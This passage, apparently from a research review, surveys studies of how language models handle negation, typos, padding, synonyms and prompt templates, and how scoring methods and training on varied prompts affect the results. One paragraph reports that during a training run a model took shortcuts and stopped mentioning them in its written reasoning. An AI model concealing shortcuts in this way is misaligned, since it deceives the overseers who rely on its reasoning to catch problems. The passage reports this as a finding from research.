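Suppose a network's hidden states, the internal activity at each word, become identical for "Where would I not want a fox?" and a rewording of it. The network may represent the same meaning for both, or it may ignore the questions and use only the answer options. Comparing these hidden states with those for "Where would I want a fox?" would help distinguish the two explanations. If these are identical too, the network has lost the word "not", which decides the answer. Hejabi and colleagues made a similar comparison.

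Even if the hidden states differ, the answer may not depend on the difference. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that models often answer negated prompts wrongly although their internal activity is sensitive to the negation. Switching off some attention in the middle-to-late layers improved their accuracy, which suggests that a shortcut there had been overriding the information about negation. Such a model is overstable because it registers the word "not" but fails to use it.

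To show that an answer depends on a particular part of the network, researchers have to change that part and see whether the answer changes. Observation alone can mislead. In Laya, there was almost no correlation (0.01) between how strongly an attention head focused on the option names and the effect of disabling that head. Interventions can be uninformative too. Khan and colleagues erased the direction that a probe used to read the name cue, but this affected the model even less than erasing a random direction, so they drew no conclusion from it. They had written down their predictions beforehand, and nine of the twelve they could score were wrong.

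Interventions are most useful when a cue and the content point to the same answer. The ordinary fine-tuned Laya answered 90.3% of the sampled questions correctly with their original names, and 90.0% when its markers had no access to those names in the four middle layers. The first score alone could not have shown that the model could do without the names, or that it would follow them when they conflicted with the descriptions.

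Such evidence also partly answers Block's objection that the same behaviour can come from different processing. If blocking the descriptions changes the answer, the network was using them. That doesn't show how it processes them, and it could still be matching a few familiar words. To test whether it does, a researcher would have to reword the descriptions, change their meaning, and repeat the intervention on each version.

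## What tests of released models show

Outsiders usually can't retrain a released model or see its training data, but they can alter its test questions and count how many answers change. In several tests published in 2026, released models were still fragile, though some of that fragility came from the tests themselves. The newest model tested was Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so the results may not hold for models released in the second half of 2026.

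### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Romanou and colleagues changed questions from existing benchmarks in four ways. They altered words (by adding typos or extra spaces, splitting or merging words, or removing common ones), padded the prompt with characters such as quotation marks or line breaks, added context such as a persona, and paraphrased the question. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

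| Model and release date | Altered words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning (August 2025) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B (April 2025) | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models handle padding far better than the open ones do, but they don't handle altered words much better. This pattern could arise if their developers trained them on varied layouts but not on typos. It could also arise if any strong model learns to ignore stray punctuation, while a typo makes a word harder to read.

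These figures overstate the typical loss because they use the worst change of each kind. Across three of the most damaging word changes, Claude lost 2.8 points when it answered directly and 2.4 when it reasoned step by step. Combining changes did much more harm. Some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3 8B's MMLU accuracy by up to about 45%, and the loss depended on their order. Alavi's certificate wouldn't cover such combinations.

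Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording. If $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ is the question and $P$ is the version of it, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]$$

The first term is large when some questions are consistently harder than others, and the second is large when the model answers some versions of the same question correctly and others incorrectly. Suppose a model answers all ten versions of one question correctly but only five of ten versions of another. The first term is then 0.0625 and the second is 0.125, so wording accounts for two thirds of the variation.

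That share was about half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. It is easy to misread because a model that guessed at random on every question would have a share of 100%. Romanou and colleagues also ran each test only once, so the share includes any random variation between runs.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used Llama-3.3-70B to replace words with synonyms or change the grammar, for example from active to passive. On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average and grammatical changes by 1.6. They conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on an abstract grasp of grammar.

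Damaged questions could explain much of that difference. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the scores of all eight models that originally scored at least 80% on MMLU by between 8.3 and 9.7 points. Strong models would all lose about the same amount if the rewriting had spoiled a fixed share of the questions. Changing "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", for example, may have spoiled a question. On SQuAD, where the researchers left the answer text in the passage unchanged, synonyms lowered F1 by 3.4 points and grammatical changes lowered it by 2.7, which suggests that rewording need not be so harmful. Paraphrasing also caused only small losses in most of the models Romanou and colleagues tested, although a language model's paraphrase may be easier to read than the original.

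Memorisation is another possible cause. MMLU has been public since 2020, so a model may have memorised some questions in training and do worse when they are reworded. Its original score would then have overstated its ability, and part of the drop would correct for that.

Larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and the drop. But three of the smallest models started at only 13% to 39% and had little to lose. On SQuAD and on AMEGA, a set of clinical questions with written answers, larger models generally lost less.

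In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) tested 12 open models from 2023 and 2024 with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They put errors into 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question. The largest loss on MMLU was 10.6%, for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini with typos. They suggest that this model had seen too few errors because its training relied on synthetic and filtered text. That explanation would support training on noisy text, but they didn't test it.

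They also changed the answer options, which altered the task. Replacing a wrong option with "None of these" slightly raised most models' accuracy on three of four benchmarks, perhaps because it removed a tempting wrong answer. Replacing the right option with "None of these" caused the largest losses on the same three benchmarks. A model then has to reject every other option, so this test is more like the ones that altered familiar riddles than like a test of invariance. When Kodavali and Singh changed instructions instead, for example by asking for four responses rather than two, average performance fell by only 2.85%.

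### How far rankings move

Romanou and colleagues found that a single change usually alters the ranking of models, but an altered ranking can mean only that two neighbouring models traded places. With the six open models they ranked, one such swap still leaves a rank correlation of 0.94. Some changes reordered the models more. When the models received no worked examples, padding with quotation marks or line breaks lowered the average correlation to between 0.63 and 0.67, while splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation left it at about 0.9.

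Kostić and colleagues found much more stable rankings on MMLU, where replacing words with synonyms reversed the order of only about 1% of pairs of models, as one would expect if the rewriting had hurt them all about equally. Grammatical changes reversed about 6% of pairs on both SQuAD and AMEGA. GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 14th to 9th on SQuAD. Such reversals matter to people using a benchmark to choose between two closely matched models, but rarely when one model is far ahead.

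### Fragility that comes from the scoring

Testers often score multiple-choice questions by counting the option the model gives the highest probability as its choice, without letting it write an answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with letting the model answer freely and having another language model judge the answer. It tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 with 12 prompt templates.

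For Gemma 2 9B on ARC, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 28 points when scoring was based on comparing probabilities and 0.5 points when the model wrote its answers. The same change raised the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models from 0.30 to 0.92. On maths problems, where the usual scoring program can recognise equivalent expressions, rankings were as stable with the program as with the judge. Much of the fragility in older tests may therefore have come from scoring that missed correct answers.

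However, a model's average score can stay stable while its answers to individual questions change. Human annotators marked Gemma's answers to 50 questions from each of three benchmarks, under all 12 templates. Gemma was either right under every template or wrong under every template on 86% of the ARC questions, but on only 52% of the GPQA questions. Whether it answered correctly therefore depended on the template for nearly half of the GPQA questions, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out in its average score. Hua and colleagues treat these figures as evidence of robustness, which is reasonable for ranking models but not for someone who asks a question once.

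Comparing probabilities can also make a model look less fragile. Seleznyov and colleagues found that the same Gemma model's accuracy varied far more when it wrote its answers. The two studies used different templates and marked written answers differently. Either method can probably exaggerate fragility if it scores answers in one form when the prompt suggests another.

In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one irrelevant word, such as "please", "banana" or an insult, to the end of each question. They tested seven models, including GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, and limited each answer to one token (a word or part of a word). Of 35 comparisons with the original questions, 24 showed a statistically significant change. When the models could answer freely, only four comparisons did, and chance alone would produce about two.

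The size of the effects also changed with the answer format. A random word lowered Gemini's accuracy from 59.1% to 45.9% with one-token answers, but only from 79.4% to 77.7% with free answers. Most of the larger drop came from arithmetic word problems, which are hard to answer without room for working, so free answers may have reduced real errors as well as scoring errors. A small effect seems to remain even with free answers. Random words lowered each of the seven models' average accuracy, although only two of those drops were significant.

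### What developers disclose

Some developers describe training against this kind of fragility. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Prompt Sensitivity* explains in unusual detail how the company prepared data for its Nemotron models. The accuracy of early versions varied by up to 15 points with the phrasing of the prompt. NVIDIA attributed this to training data in which the instructions nearly always had the same form. The models could solve the problems but put their answers in the wrong format when the instructions changed.

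NVIDIA left the problems unchanged and used a language model to vary the instructions around them. NVIDIA started with ten answer formats and five general instructions, then varied six features, including tone, length and the order of the parts. It used other prompts to check each result, and about 15% to 20% failed at least one basic check, for example because the instruction no longer matched the required answer format. In the final mixture, 25% of the question-answering examples had the standard instructions and 75% had varied ones. NVIDIA found that too much variety made models worse at the standard format.

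*NeMo Data Designer* (2026) gives a rare before-and-after comparison, in which Nemotron 3 Nano's sensitivity to prompts fell by roughly half with this training across science, general knowledge, maths and programming benchmarks. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) compares the finished model with two others of similar size. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts, in percentage points, after averaging eight runs per prompt.

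| Benchmark | Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.42 | 0.59 | 1.91 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.41 | 0.31 | 1.46 |
| Competition maths | 0.77 | 0.51 | 1.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.02 |

Nemotron is the most stable on two benchmarks and Qwen on the other two. Some of the remaining variation may be random, so the smallest differences mean little. The test prompts varied in wording, level of detail, answer format and the position of the problem, much as the training prompts did, so the result shows transfer to similar prompts. NVIDIA's own diagnosis suggests that much of the gain came from better answer formatting rather than better understanding of the problems.

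Testing a model only with varied instructions can miss its sensitivity to the wording of questions. GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro varied by about 1.5 points when the instructions changed, but Kostić and colleagues found that it lost 9.6 points on MMLU when synonyms replaced words in the questions and options. Synonyms that spoiled some questions may account for part of that loss.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a related problem from a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. As with training on a known perturbation, the measured sign of a problem became less common while the problem remained. However, the penalty also taught the model to leave out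 information that its developers could have used to spot the shortcuts. Shuffling answer options gives a model no such reason to conceal anything, and a tester can still expose other weaknesses by changing the question in a new way.

### What would separate broad from narrow improvement

If a new model is more robust than an old one, its developer may have trained it on varied prompts, or it may know more of the answers. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Romanou and colleagues have released their altered questions, as have Kostić and colleagues, so a later model could also do well on those questions because it was trained on them.

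Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 14B on medical questions and then shuffled the wrong options in a test. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 82.5%, which they contrast with losses of 4% to 6% that other researchers had reported for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But those losses came from different medical questions, and Kansal and Jha report no shuffled test of Qwen before its training. The small drop may therefore reflect their method, the questions or robustness that Qwen already had. Controlled experiments on option order avoid this problem by testing the same model before and after training.

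A more informative comparison would test released models on the same questions with both old, published perturbations and newly invented ones. Researchers would first match the two sets for difficulty on a model that predates both. Suppose each set lowers that older model's accuracy by 8 points, and the old perturbations lower a newer model's accuracy by only 2. If the new perturbations also lower the newer model's accuracy by 2 points, its robustness has improved broadly. If they lower it by 7, the improvement is mostly confined to the published set, with a transfer ratio of 1/6 (0.17). Better general knowledge should help with both sets, so it is less likely to explain a large difference between them.

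Mintun and colleagues ran a similar test on images, using corruptions unlike those in the standard benchmark but about as hard for an ordinary network. A version for language models would need new kinds of perturbations that stay private until after the test. It would also need edits that change the meaning of the text, to detect overstability, where a model gives the same answer even though the meaning has changed.

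Romanou and colleagues' padding results weakly suggest that developers had not trained Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B specifically against quotation marks, the padding commonly used in earlier studies. Romanou and colleagues also tested other characters, and large numbers of quotation marks did more damage in both models than spaces or line breaks. If developers had trained against quotation marks, one would expect them to do less damage. But nobody had matched the characters for difficulty, and quotation marks may be more disruptive because they can change how a reader interprets the text inside them.
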